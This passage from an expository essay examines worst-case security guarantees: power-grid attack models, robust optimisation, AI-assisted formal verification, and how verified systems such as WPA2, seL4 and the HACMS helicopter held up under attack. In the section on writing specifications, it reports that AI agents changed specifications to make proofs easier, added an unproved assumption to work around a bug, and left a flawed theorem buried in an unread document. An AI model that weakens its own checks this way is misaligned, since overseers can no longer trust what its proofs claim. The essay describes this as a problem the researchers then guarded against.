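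4. The new flows give a second bound, 100 + 100*x₃*.
5. No pair of lines can shed more than 100 megawatts under both bounds, so the search is over.

The assumption behind the bounds can fail. Suppose power divides equally between two parallel lines, one able to carry 100 megawatts and the other only 10. The large line alone can deliver 100 megawatts. With both connected, the limit on the small line holds the total to 20, so repairing a line can reduce the power that can be delivered. Losing a generator can also reduce delivered power by more than the generator's output if it was relieving a congested line.

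Salmeron and colleagues ran thousands of rounds without seeing a violation of the assumption. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the method examines the attacks with the highest bounds and is therefore less likely to examine an attack whose bound is wrongly low. A certificate would require proving the assumption for the grid in question.

### What the grid studies found

*Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (Salmeron, Wood and Baldick, 2004), the first study in this series, used a heuristic that searches for damaging attacks without proving that it has found the worst one. It found that six attackers could cut off 1,373 of the 2,850 megawatts of load on a standard test grid, or 48%, assuming that it takes one person to attack an overhead line, two for a transformer and three for a substation. The search took about 200 seconds in the hardest cases.

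The 2009 study used a real regional grid in the United States with more than 5,000 buses, 5,000 lines and 1,000 transformers. The load was close to 70 gigawatts. With the same attack budget, the worst attack depended on whether the attacker wanted to cut the most power at the peak or the most energy before repairs were complete:

| Attacker's aim | Targets in the worst attack found | Peak power lost | Energy lost | Time on a laptop | Remaining gap |
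|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut peak power | 6 lines, 3 buses, 1 substation | 8.4 gigawatts | 232 gigawatt-hours | 60 minutes | 10.9% |
| Cut total energy | 5 substations | 6.3 gigawatts | 1,095 gigawatt-hours | 57 minutes | 1% |

There are more than 250 billion ways to choose five of the grid's 500 substations, but the method needed only 389 rounds. In the first case, the gap between the worst attack found and the upper bound means that an attack about 11% worse might exist, so a proof would have to use the upper bound. An operator who measured only peak power would overlook the attack that deprives customers of almost five times as much energy. The researchers chose the repair times for demonstration and called them generally optimistic, so real energy losses could be larger.

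These studies do not model failures that spread in the first moments after an attack. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) adds them. After each attack, its program calculates which other lines would overload and trip before the operator can react, then models the operator's response to the combined damage. The tests covered grids with 14 to 4,661 buses and attacks on one to eight lines, and each run was limited to 30 minutes on a laptop.

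Allowing for these extra failures raised the worst-case load shed by 61% on average in normal conditions and 136% under heavy load. The difference was largest for attacks on a single line. In a 240-bus grid, the worst attack on three lines shed 14.5% of the load in the standard model and 25.1% in the new one, although the two attacks differed by one line. On average, only about half of the standard model's targets appeared in the new model's attack, so an operator who used the standard model might protect the wrong lines.

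Separating the calculation of the extra failures from the rest made the method much faster:

| Model | Average time per bus, 1 line attacked | Average time per bus, 8 lines attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, without extra failures | 9 milliseconds | 93 milliseconds |
| Extra failures calculated separately | 18 milliseconds | 123 milliseconds |
| Everything in one optimization | 211 milliseconds | 930 milliseconds |

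The all-in-one version could not finish within the limit on grids with more than 300 buses. A detailed simulator of the grid's first moments after an attack found attacks about 13% more damaging than those the simple calculation found, but it took almost two hours to find an attack on two lines, compared with four minutes for the simple calculation. Chio and colleagues couldn't explore attacks on more than two lines with the simulator.

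Chio and colleagues' results are better evidence of danger than of safety. They use a heuristic bound from *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (2024), which is based on the power each line carries. But when failures spread, losing a line can interrupt far more power than the line was carrying. They prove that separating the calculations produces the same bounds as combining them, but they don't prove that the bounds hold once failures spread. The attacks they found are real in their model, so their main conclusion stands, but worse attacks may exist.

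### Choosing what to protect

An operator who knows the worst attack still has to decide what to protect. The defender–attacker–defender model, which Parnell and colleagues proposed for bioterrorism, adds this decision:

*min over protection plans, max over attacks, min over the operator's responses, of the load shed.*

In 2009 Salmeron and colleagues could not solve this three-level problem for large grids. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues have since proved that it is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, the class one level above NP. Checking a protection plan means checking a claim about every attack, so even a correct plan may have no short proof that it is correct. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues also note that the problem has no compact single-level version, so taking the dual can't reduce the three levels to one. In a related problem, a defender vaccinates part of a network, an attacker infects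 some of it, and the defender then isolates other parts. That problem is harder still, because it is complete for the next level up.

The practical methods avoid listing all the attacks in advance. Constraint generation starts with an empty list and adds one attack at a time. Suppose a grid has six components, A to F, the attacker can destroy any two, and the operator can protect two. An attack fails if either target is protected. Five of the 15 possible attacks shed 50 megawatts or more, and the others shed at most 30:

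| Attacks on the list | Components protected | Worst attack left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A and B, 90 megawatts |
| AB | B | C and D, 80 megawatts |
| AB, CD | B and C | A and E, 70 megawatts |
| AB, CD, AE | A and C | D and F, 60 megawatts |
| AB, CD, AE, DF | A and D | E and F, 50 megawatts |

The attacks AB, CD and EF have no components in common, so no plan that protects two components can block all three, and the mildest of them sheds 50 megawatts. Protecting A and D limits the damage to that amount, so the search can stop here. B was the first component protected, but it isn't in the final plan.

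*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) uses this method to divide a network of car chargers into segments, so that an attacker can overload fewer power lines. It proves that the method always eventually finds the best design, but says this may take a long time on large grids. *Electric power system security* (2025) uses the method for a planner who faces several attackers, each with a finite list of possible attacks.

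In *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025), Tönges, Härtel and Braun instead list the most damaging attacks before choosing what to protect. For each of several grids with up to 120 buses, they found 216 to 526 attacks on up to four components. Choosing the best components to protect then took about a second. In the grids that drew power from a larger one, protecting a single component, usually a transformer, cut the worst loss roughly in half.

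The operator can reuse the list when the budget changes, and people can read it, which probably makes the resulting plan easier to accept. The list supports a guarantee only if it runs from the worst attack downwards with no gaps. Then the first attack on the list that a plan fails to block is the worst one left. The best single component to protect may not be part of the best plan for a larger budget, as in the six-component example.

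When the defender uses a mixed strategy, both sides may have too many options to list. For example, ten guards can cover 1,000 sites in about 10²³ ways. A double-oracle method starts with a few guard rosters and a few targets and solves that small game. It then searches for another roster that does better against the attacker's current strategy, and another target that does better against the defender's. It adds any that it finds and solves the game again. When neither side can improve, the solution of the small game also solves the full one if the game is zero-sum. The method often reaches this point after adding only a small fraction of each side's options, but in the worst case it may have to add nearly all of them.

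### Letting AI search for attacks

AI can do part of this searching. US Department of Energy officials said it was already helping to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Tönges and colleagues designed their method to accept attacks from learning-based tools as well as optimization.

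An AI system is well suited to the early rounds of constraint generation. When it suggests an attack, the operator can calculate the damage and add the attack to the list. A bad suggestion wastes only one calculation. But the method may stop only when no worse attack exists, so the last round needs an exact solver or a proof that a checker can verify. In the six-component example, an AI system that overlooked the attack on E and F would lead the operator to believe that the damage could not exceed 30 megawatts, when the true limit is 50.

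Attacks through computer networks raise a further problem, because the attacker's possible moves include exploiting weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Steffenson points out in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious weaknesses across every major operating system and web browser. Each one may add a step to the paths an attacker could take. An operator who had checked every path through the known weaknesses would have to check again after each discovery.

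### Checking many attacks at once

An abstraction is a simpler model that treats many different situations as one. It is sound if it permits everything the real system permits. Proving that a sound abstraction is safe therefore proves that the real system is safe, and any error can only make the real system look less safe than it is.

Suppose an attacker can switch on any 1,000 of 10,000 car chargers, each of which draws 7 kilowatts. The number of possible choices has more than a thousand digits, but the extra load is at most 7 megawatts whichever chargers the attacker picks. If every power line involved has 10 megawatts to spare, one comparison covers all the choices.

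If each line has only 5 megawatts to spare, this test fails, but the system may still be safe. The engineer can use a finer abstraction that counts the chargers on each line. If no line serves more than 600 of them, the attacker can add at most 4.2 megawatts to any one line, and the proof succeeds. Engineers can often start with the crudest model and add detail only where a proof fails.

Most of the grid studies use a linear approximation of power flow, and Tönges and colleagues note that a more accurate model can produce different worst attacks and greater damage. An attack found in the linear model is a good reason to investigate, but a proof that the model allows no attack doesn't apply to the real grid unless someone bounds the approximation's error.

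### Removing the means of causing harm

Researchers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory work in the opposite direction. Their method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, starts from the outcomes an organization can't accept. Steffenson, who manages research there, describes three steps. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail, work out exactly how the system delivers them, and then change the design so that no digital attack can cause the worst failures.

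For the tank, the unacceptable outcome could be an uncontrolled spill. Suppose 40 networked devices influence the inflow, the drain and the level readings. An attacker could take over any of about a trillion combinations of them. Instead of checking each one, the engineers might fit an overflow pipe just below the brim that drains into a basin and can carry 3 units per step. Like the always-open drain of 3, the pipe can carry the largest possible inflow, so the tank can't overflow its brim even if the attacker controls all 40 devices. The proof compares the pipe's capacity with the largest inflow, and new weaknesses in the software don't affect it.

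Redesign can save a great deal of computing, and the crudest abstraction is good enough because the engineer can assume that every device is hostile. The analysis also doesn't have to be repeated after each software update, but the pipe and basin have to be paid for. Steffenson argues that redesign is becoming more competitive as the costs of monitoring and responding to attacks rise. That is plausible, particularly now that AI finds weaknesses so quickly, but Steffenson gives no figures, and the laboratory has an interest in promoting its own method.

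The proof still depends on physical assumptions. The supply pipe must be too narrow to deliver more than 3 units per step, and the overflow must stay unblocked. The basin must also be large enough to hold the overflow until someone can reach the site and close the inflow by hand. If that takes 100 steps, the basin may need to hold 300 units. If a networked pump empties the basin, the attacker may be able to stop the pump, so the engineers must also trace what the new equipment depends on.

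Some functions are also hard to put beyond the reach of a digital attack. A mechanical pipe can prevent a spill, but no device that simple can coordinate hundreds of generators across a region. Steffenson aims to limit how much harm an attacker can do through such systems rather than disconnect them, and the defender may still need to run the attack searches on whatever remains connected.

The method also protects against only the outcomes on the list. For example, the overflow pipe would not help a hospital that needs the tank to stay full.

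## What a worst-case guarantee costs in capacity, labour and secrecy

A worst-case guarantee reduces the capacity an operator can promise to customers. Suppose ten feeders, the lines that bring power into a district, each carry 10 megawatts. If an attacker can disable any one of them, the operator can promise 90 megawatts. The promise falls to 80 megawatts if the attacker can disable any two, and to 70 if the attacker can disable any three.

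Covering chance failures takes less spare capacity than covering an attack. If each feeder is out of service 1% of the time and the outages are independent, three or more are out together for about an hour a year. An operator who accepts that hour can promise 80 megawatts. Covering the loss of any three feeders an attacker chooses reduces that promise by another 10 megawatts.

Smaller feeders reduce the capacity lost in the worst case. Twenty 5-megawatt feeders still deliver 85 megawatts after three are disabled. But this helps only if the attacker has to disable each feeder separately. If all the feeders run through one trench, a single explosion can cut all twenty.

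### How many things can go wrong together

Robust optimisation looks for the best plan that works for every value the uncertain quantities might take. Early versions let every quantity take its worst value at once, which often made the plans very expensive. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a number, Γ, that limits how many quantities can go wrong together. For a total supply, the guarantee becomes

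*guaranteed supply = forecast supply − the sum of the Γ largest possible shortfalls.*

With the ten feeders and Γ = 3, this gives 70 megawatts. If the original planning problem is linear, the version with Γ is linear too, so ordinary software can solve it without listing the combinations.

Bertsimas and Sim also showed how to choose Γ when the errors are random. With *n* uncertain quantities, the probability of breaking the guarantee is at most

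*exp(−Γ²/2n).*

For example, 100 solar farms might each be forecast to deliver 10 megawatts but actually deliver anything from 8 to 12. To guard against every farm falling to 8 at once, the operator could promise only 800 megawatts. With Γ = 30, the operator could promise 940 megawatts, and the chance of falling short would be at most 1.1% according to the formula.

That bound assumes the farms' errors are independent, and that each farm is as likely to exceed its forecast as to fall short by the same amount. An attacker who takes over 31 farms can hold them all at 8 megawatts. If the others deliver their forecasts, the total is 938 megawatts, which is less than promised. To protect against an attacker, Γ has to be the number of farms the attacker can control at once, and the formula is no help in choosing it.

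The difference grows with the size of the system. To keep the bound at 1%, Γ only has to grow with the square root of *n*, so it is about 30 for 100 farms and about 300, or 3%, for 10,000. But if all the farms run the same control software, one flaw may let an attacker control every farm, however many there are. Buying from several suppliers can help more than adding farms. If no supplier's software runs more than 25 of the 100 farms, an attacker with a single flaw cannot lower the total below 950.

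### Paying for attacks that may never come

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it spends too much on unlikely attacks. This objection is serious, because money spent on a third feeder can't also pay for a hospital generator. If holding back 10 megawatts costs £1 million a year and prevents an attack that would cost £50 million, the reserve pays for itself only if the attack is more than 2% likely each year. A worst-case guarantee doesn't take this probability into account. Brown and Cox's divided budget had the same weakness if the attacker did no research.

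Attackers have limited resources, so an operator has to cover only as many losses as an attacker could plausibly cause. The operator can also make different promises to different customers. With ten 10-megawatt feeders, it can guarantee 70 megawatts to hospitals and waterworks even if three feeders are lost, and sell the other 30 at a discount to customers who agree to go without after an attack. The guarantee then costs the operator that discount, and no equipment has to stand idle.

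Another answer is robust satisficing. The planner decides how bad an outcome is acceptable, then picks the plan that stays acceptable under the largest errors in the estimates. Suppose the best estimate is that the £50 million attack has a 1% chance of happening each year. An operator who can accept an expected cost of £1.2 million a year should buy the reserve, because it costs £1 million a year however likely the attack is. If the limit is £0.8 million, the reserve costs too much, but going without it is acceptable as long as the true chance of attack is no more than 1.6% a year.

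Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2015), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, apply this to national defence, where governments have no reliable probabilities. Their planner has a best estimate of the chance of an attack and of the damage it would do. The robustness of a budget is

*the largest α for which expected welfare stays acceptable when either estimate is wrong by up to a fraction α.*

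The planner can buy precision weapons and surveillance, which keep losses low in most attacks, or large conventional forces, which do more to prevent catastrophic ones. The table gives spending as a share of national income, and losses of welfare as equivalent cuts in consumption:

| Largest acceptable loss | Precision weapons | Conventional forces | Error tolerated | Loss if the estimates are right |
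|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 3.8% | None | None |
| 5% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 18% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10.3% | 39% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 22.1% | 107% | 12.8% |

A planner who will accept a 5% loss raises total spending from 8.4% to 12.4% of income, mostly for conventional forces. If the estimates are right, this caution costs only half a percent.

Ben-Gad and colleagues say the budget in the first row has no robustness, which is a little unfair because that row allows no loss. If a 5% loss were acceptable, that budget could tolerate some error too, though less than 18%. A bigger problem is that the method measures errors in proportion to the estimates. If the estimated chance of an attack is 1%, an error of 18% raises it only to 1.18%, whereas threat estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An outcome with an estimated probability of zero also stays at zero, however large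 α is. The figures come from hypothetical formulas, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't show what any country should spend.

A planner can also hedge between different models of the threat. The operator of the three substations had 60 units of protection and faced either a storm or a saboteur. The storm could equally well be a vandal who picks targets out of habit, with known probabilities. For each limit on the saboteur's damage, the operator can work out the plan that does best against the vandal:

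| Limit on damage from the worst attack (£ million) | Units at each substation | Expected damage from the vandal (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0, 20, 40 | 38 |
| 80 | 20, 0, 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 30, 10, 20 | 45 |
| 60 | 40, 20, 0 | 50 |

Lowering the limit from 100 to 80 raises expected damage by only £2 million, while lowering it from 70 to 60 raises it by £5 million. An operator who can't say how likely sabotage is might still reasonably accept the smaller increase but not the larger one.

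### The labour of proof

Proofs about software have mainly required expert time. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart). According to NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre that built it, the project took 25 person-years, including 12 to verify the kernel and 10 to build the formal tools. NICTA estimated that doing it again would take six person-years, while building a similar kernel by traditional engineering would take four to six.

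The seL4 proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. ARIA gives a figure of 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, a line count that includes assembly and start-up code the original proof left out. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later work that extended the proof to the compiled program and to access control.

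Other projects needed similar amounts of proof. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, which translates a large part of C into processor instructions and preserves the safety properties proved of the source code. According to ARIA, CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. CertiKOS, another kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026).

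AI has cut this cost quickly. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications and asked them for both the code and a proof that it was correct. They used three languages whose tools can check such proofs:

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
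| Verus (for Rust programs) | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The second column shows the results from using only one model, though people often quote the first. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, so even the Dafny result fell far short of verifying a kernel.

In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported success rates of up to 77.6% on proofs from seL4, and an average reduction of 71% in the effort experts spent writing proofs. In April, *PROMISE* still described such methods as "far from scaling to large verification developments", but that assessment was out of date within months.

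Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave a general coding agent the statements of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. With up to 30 attempts at each lemma and error messages from a proof checker after each failure, the agent proved them all without expert help. The existing Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. The agent also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet carried over to a version of Iris in another proof language, which makes simple copying less likely.

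Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified the whole of xv6, a teaching kernel, in 102 days. At 6,657 lines of code, xv6 is about the same size as the verified part of seL4. AI agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proofs and specifications. Even if both researchers worked every day, the project took less than 0.6 person-years, around a tenth of NICTA's estimate for repeating seL4. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different properties, and the xv6 proof builds on Iris and an existing processor model. It still suggests that labour is no longer the main obstacle to verifying a program of this size.

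Keeping a proof up to date also takes less labour than it used to, which matters when attackers keep finding new weaknesses. The xv6 proof is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any change to the source code breaks large parts of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that an agent could repair the proofs within several hours. Some of the cost has moved from salaries to computing. ARIA expects each of its teams of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing in every eight-week cycle.

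### Why people still write the specification

A proof checker can confirm that a proof matches a statement, but not that the statement is the one people needed. An AI system asked to prove that a tank never overflows could make the statement true by shutting the inflow permanently. Similarly, models in the vericoding tests sometimes met weak specifications with trivial programs. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

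Experts make mistakes in specifications too. While verifying seL4, NICTA found about 150 errors in the specification and 160 in the C code. A proof attempt can reveal such errors when the specification and the code disagree, but not a requirement that both omit.

There was nearly a worse mistake in the xv6 project. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a crash, but it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, so it didn't cover any files that had been saved. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished, and then had to complete the missing proof.

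Early in the project, agents also sometimes changed a specification to simplify its proof, and one added an unproved assumption to get around a bug in xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put specifications and proofs in separate files to make clear which files the agents should not change. They also used software to list every assumption behind the final theorem.

AI makes specifications easier to test. The researchers gave an agent rough specifications, expected the proofs to fail, and used the failures to find the difficult cases. They could also leave most of the intermediate specifications unaudited, because errors there would make the final proof fail. To understand what the final theorem claims, a reader still has to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and a 21,000-line model of the processor, out of 1.6 million lines in all. The processor model also contained a bug, which the proof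 exposed.

The attacker model is harder to test this way. The xv6 theorem shows that arbitrary programs running in a restricted mode can't corrupt the kernel. It doesn't show that one program can't read another's data. Stopping an attacker who wants to steal passwords depends on that second property, but no proof would fail because it was missing, since the theorem is true without it. An AI system can suggest attacks that people have overlooked, but somebody who knows the site has to decide whether an intruder could reach the manual valve.

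Other choices are about values. The people who live in a town should decide how long to go without water to avoid a flood. ARIA is funding research on ways for affected groups to agree on acceptable risks, and on tools that help people find hidden assumptions in specifications.

### What to publish

ARIA makes its teams publish their specifications and proofs because outsiders can trust a verified system only if they can inspect the claims and the evidence. The teams keep ownership of the software. ARIA's red team can spend six weeks watching each system being built before attacking the system for a week.

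In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A worst-case guarantee meets this standard if it assumes the attacker knows the design. The defender can then publish the design without invalidating the guarantee, and needs to keep secret only the keys and each day's random choices.

The assumptions are more sensitive because they show attackers what the guarantee doesn't cover. Attackers who know it covers any two losses can plan for three, and if they know the proof leaves out a manual valve, they can target the valve. But if the assumptions are secret, outside reviewers can't check whether the list of attacker moves is incomplete.

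Whether to publish a specification depends on who is likely to find its gaps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has a serious gap. If the specification stays secret, attackers find the gap 30% of the time, so the risk that they find one is 6%. If the operator publishes it, outside reviewers find three-quarters of such gaps and the operator fixes them, but attackers find 90% of the rest, so the risk is 4.5%. With these attacker success rates, publishing is better as long as reviewers find more than two-thirds of the gaps. If AI tools let attackers find 60% of the gaps in a secret design, that threshold falls to one-third.

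This argument assumes that the operator can fix a gap before attackers use it. That is realistic for a software update but less so for a substation that would take years to rebuild. For the substation, it makes sense to show the specification to a trusted red team first and publish it after the repairs.

ARIA accepts that some applications will contain sensitive parts, and is interested in proofs that outsiders can check without seeing private details. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why, so an operator might use one to hide a plant's layout. Outsiders would still need to read the specification and the attacker model to know what had been proved.

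Openness can also prevent attacks. An attacker who would gain 10 from a success, must spend 2 to try, and believes the chance of success is 50% has an expected gain of 5, so the attack looks worthwhile. If a published proof convinces the attacker that the chance is only 10%, the expected gain falls to 1, which is less than the 2 spent, and the attack no longer looks worthwhile. Openness deters only attackers who underestimate the defence, and it may encourage those who overestimate it.

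In the model that Ben-Gad and colleagues use, raising defence spending from 10% to 20% of national income lowers the estimated chance of an attack over a decade from just under 40% to just under 30%. An adversary who couldn't see the extra forces would have no reason to be deterred by them.

A defender can't always reveal strengths and hide weaknesses. If well-protected substations publish their guarantees, attackers may reasonably suspect that the ones publishing nothing are poorly protected.

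## How verified defences have fared under attack

Researchers have spent years looking for ways around several published proofs. When they succeeded, they usually exploited something the proof assumed or left out, not an error in its reasoning.

### A handshake that was secure on its own

In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of KU Leuven in Belgium, announced KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks. An attacker within radio range could decrypt other people's traffic and sometimes forge it. The verification company Galois wrote in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* that the privacy WPA2 was meant to provide was completely lost, even though researchers had proved parts of the protocol secure.

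A device joining a WPA2 network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. A 2005 proof showed that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms who is at each end. Cryptographers had also proved that the encryption protects traffic, as long as a device never uses the same counter value twice with one key.

Both proofs are still valid, but neither covers key installation, the step between them. After the two sides agree on a key, the device installs it and resets the counter to its starting value. The standard allowed a device to install the same key again, so counter values could repeat, and the encryption proof no longer applied. The model behind the 2005 proof didn't include installation, so nobody working within that model could have found the problem.

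The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), argued that people had examined the handshake and the encryption separately but hardly ever together. He also blamed the standards body, whose closed meetings and hard-to-obtain documents discouraged outside review. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, later built the first model detailed enough to reveal KRACK. They found no attack on the keys between a device and its access point once the standard had been patched twice, which nobody had formally shown before. The standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the work took about 12 person-months. That seems a small effort for a protocol used by billions of devices, but it had taken a successful attack to show which parts of the protocol the model needed to include.

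### Leaks beneath verified code

WPA3, the successor to WPA2, uses a different handshake, which also had a security proof. In 2019 Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen showed that the time some devices took to carry out the handshake leaked information about the network password, a kind of leak called a side channel. The proof covered the messages that devices send, but not the time they spend computing them.

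Processors have side channels too. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, so the program's data are still as the processor's manual specifies. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small fast memory, which affect how long later operations take. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use such traces to read data they should not be able to access.

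The verified kernel seL4 ran on some of the processors affected by Meltdown. One of its proofs shows that, in a suitable configuration, a program can't learn another program's secrets through memory or the kernel's services. The proof still held because its model of the processor includes memory and registers but not timing. The researchers had listed this exclusion when they published the proof in 2013. After Meltdown, the developers added a setting that hides most of the kernel's data from this kind of leak.

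*Time Protection* (2019), by Qian Ge and colleagues, describes a version of seL4 that gives programs separate parts of the cache and clears other traces when the processor switches between them. On some chips a small leak remained because the hardware provided no way to clear everything. A proof that covers timing therefore needs a guarantee from the processor's designers as well as a better kernel.

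ARIA wants to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the hardware, because an attacker can still operate in any layer below the verified one. It acknowledges that this isn't yet routine. Often the only description of a processor's behaviour is hundreds of pages of prose, whose ambiguities emerge when two manufacturers read them differently.

For protective actions, a leak matters mostly because of what it lets the attacker do next. An attacker who reads the reactor controller's memory may find the key that authorises opening a valve. Keeping that key on a separate device that runs nobody else's programs would remove many of these leaks without a new proof.

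### Bugs where verified code meets the rest

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems whose developers had published machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each coordinate several computers, for example so that all of them keep the same records. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

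| Where the bug was | Number | What the proof had taken for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | That messages and saved data would arrive as the model described |
| Specification | 3 | That the statement proved was the one users needed |
| Verification tools | 2 | That a report of success meant the proof had passed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

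Some of these bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. One of the tool bugs could make the software report a pass for any program. The specification errors were less dramatic. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of a specification that may leave unclear whether a server can carry out the same request twice.

The empty row at the bottom of the table is as important as the others. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*) pointed out that the researchers had searched specifically for protocol bugs, in work that took more than eight months, and found none, though they had found plenty in unverified systems. Jones (2017) replied that this was the wrong comparison, because someone deciding how to spend a fixed budget needs to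 know whether proof produces more reliable software than the same money spent on other methods of checking.

Jones is right that the study can't answer that question, but it does help a defender decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests the boundaries of verified code and can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They were studying reliability, not attacks, but an attacker who found one of these bugs might be able to trigger it at will.

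### What the HACMS red team could and couldn't do

The best evidence for verified defences comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. It aimed to build vehicles that hackers couldn't take over. One of its first vehicles was a small quadcopter. At the start of the programme, a red team could take control of it in flight.

Engineers then rebuilt its software. Galois wrote flight code in a new language that rules out common memory errors, and other teams worked on the operating system and on checking how the parts fitted together. The red team came back with the full source code and six weeks to attack, but found no way to break in.

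The second aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to Kevin Hartnett's 2016 account in *Quanta Magazine*, the team already controlled one part of the helicopter's computer system when the exercise began in the summer of 2015, and again had six weeks. The team couldn't get from there to the flight controls. In a February 2017 flight with a safety pilot on board, attacks from rogue camera software and a virus on a maintenance worker's USB stick compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely.

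The engineers put the helicopter's untrusted programs in separate compartments and relied on seL4's proofs to keep them there, so even faulty or malicious camera software couldn't endanger the flight. This takes much less work than proving every program correct, and it also limits the damage from attacks that compromise one of them.

The red team had broken into the quadcopter before the rebuild, so the team's later failure can't easily be put down to lack of skill. But the rebuild changed the language, the operating system and the communications together, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The exercise also tested only software. Someone who jammed the radio or sent false satellite signals could have disrupted a flight without violating anything the engineers had proved.

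Most public accounts of HACMS come from people who worked on it. ARIA's funding call cites a 2017 paper on the programme. Its lead author, Kathleen Fisher, set up HACMS at DARPA and is now ARIA's chief executive. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication would be useful.

### Does software favour the defender?

ARIA cites HACMS to support its view that "pure cyber" conflict, where attacks consist only of sending bits to code over a network or another connection, naturally favours defence. Attackers seem to have the advantage today because a defender has to secure every entry point and an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses. ARIA thinks this is a result of how people currently write software.

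The argument has three steps:

1. An attacker who can only send bits has a bounded set of things to try, and engineers can in principle describe all of them.
2. Such an attacker wins by driving the code into a state its designers didn't intend.
3. If a proof shows that no input can do this, the attacker has nothing left to find, however skilled they are.

Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, the programme director's letter inviting applications to the call, contrasts proving that bugs are absent with finding and patching them. AI helps both sides find bugs, but the defender also has to install each fix on old systems that can't easily be switched off, and the attacker can use that delay. A proof removes whole classes of bugs before the code ships.

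The first step is persuasive for software but wouldn't be for a building, where an intruder might bring a tool nobody had considered. The second step is weaker, because "intended" usually means "allowed by the specification". WPA2 devices were vulnerable because they followed the standard. In 2023, researchers published Terrapin, a similar weakness in the SSH protocol that let an attacker on the network delete certain messages without either side noticing. A server proved to follow the SSH standards and their common extensions would have had the same weakness.

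ARIA's example targets are inconsistent about what a proof must cover. For a server that uses TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, the proof has to cover both the protocol's security and the code's faithfulness to it, while the sketch for SSH mainly requires faithfulness. ARIA also leaves side channels out of the TLS proof, although an attacker who measures response times over a network only exchanges bits, which seems to fit ARIA's own definition of pure cyber.

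### How much of the damage is purely cyber?

ARIA estimates that 30–40% of losses fall under "pure cyber", a category that excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. It estimates that a robust defence could be worth a trillion pounds a year or more.

The 30–40% figure is less certain than it looks because the two annual industry reports ARIA cites, from Google's Mandiant and from Verizon, count how intruders got in, not how much each intrusion cost. In Mandiant's 2025 report, 33% of investigated intrusions with a known starting point began with the exploitation of a software weakness. Verizon's figure for breaches that year was 20%. The share of losses would be lower than the share of incidents if expensive attacks more often begin with a deceived employee, and higher if they more often begin with a software flaw.

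Attackers can also change their methods. If *f* is the share of losses that is purely cyber, *c* the part of it that verified software prevents, and *s* the part of those prevented losses that attackers recover by other means, the overall reduction is

*f × c × (1 − s).*

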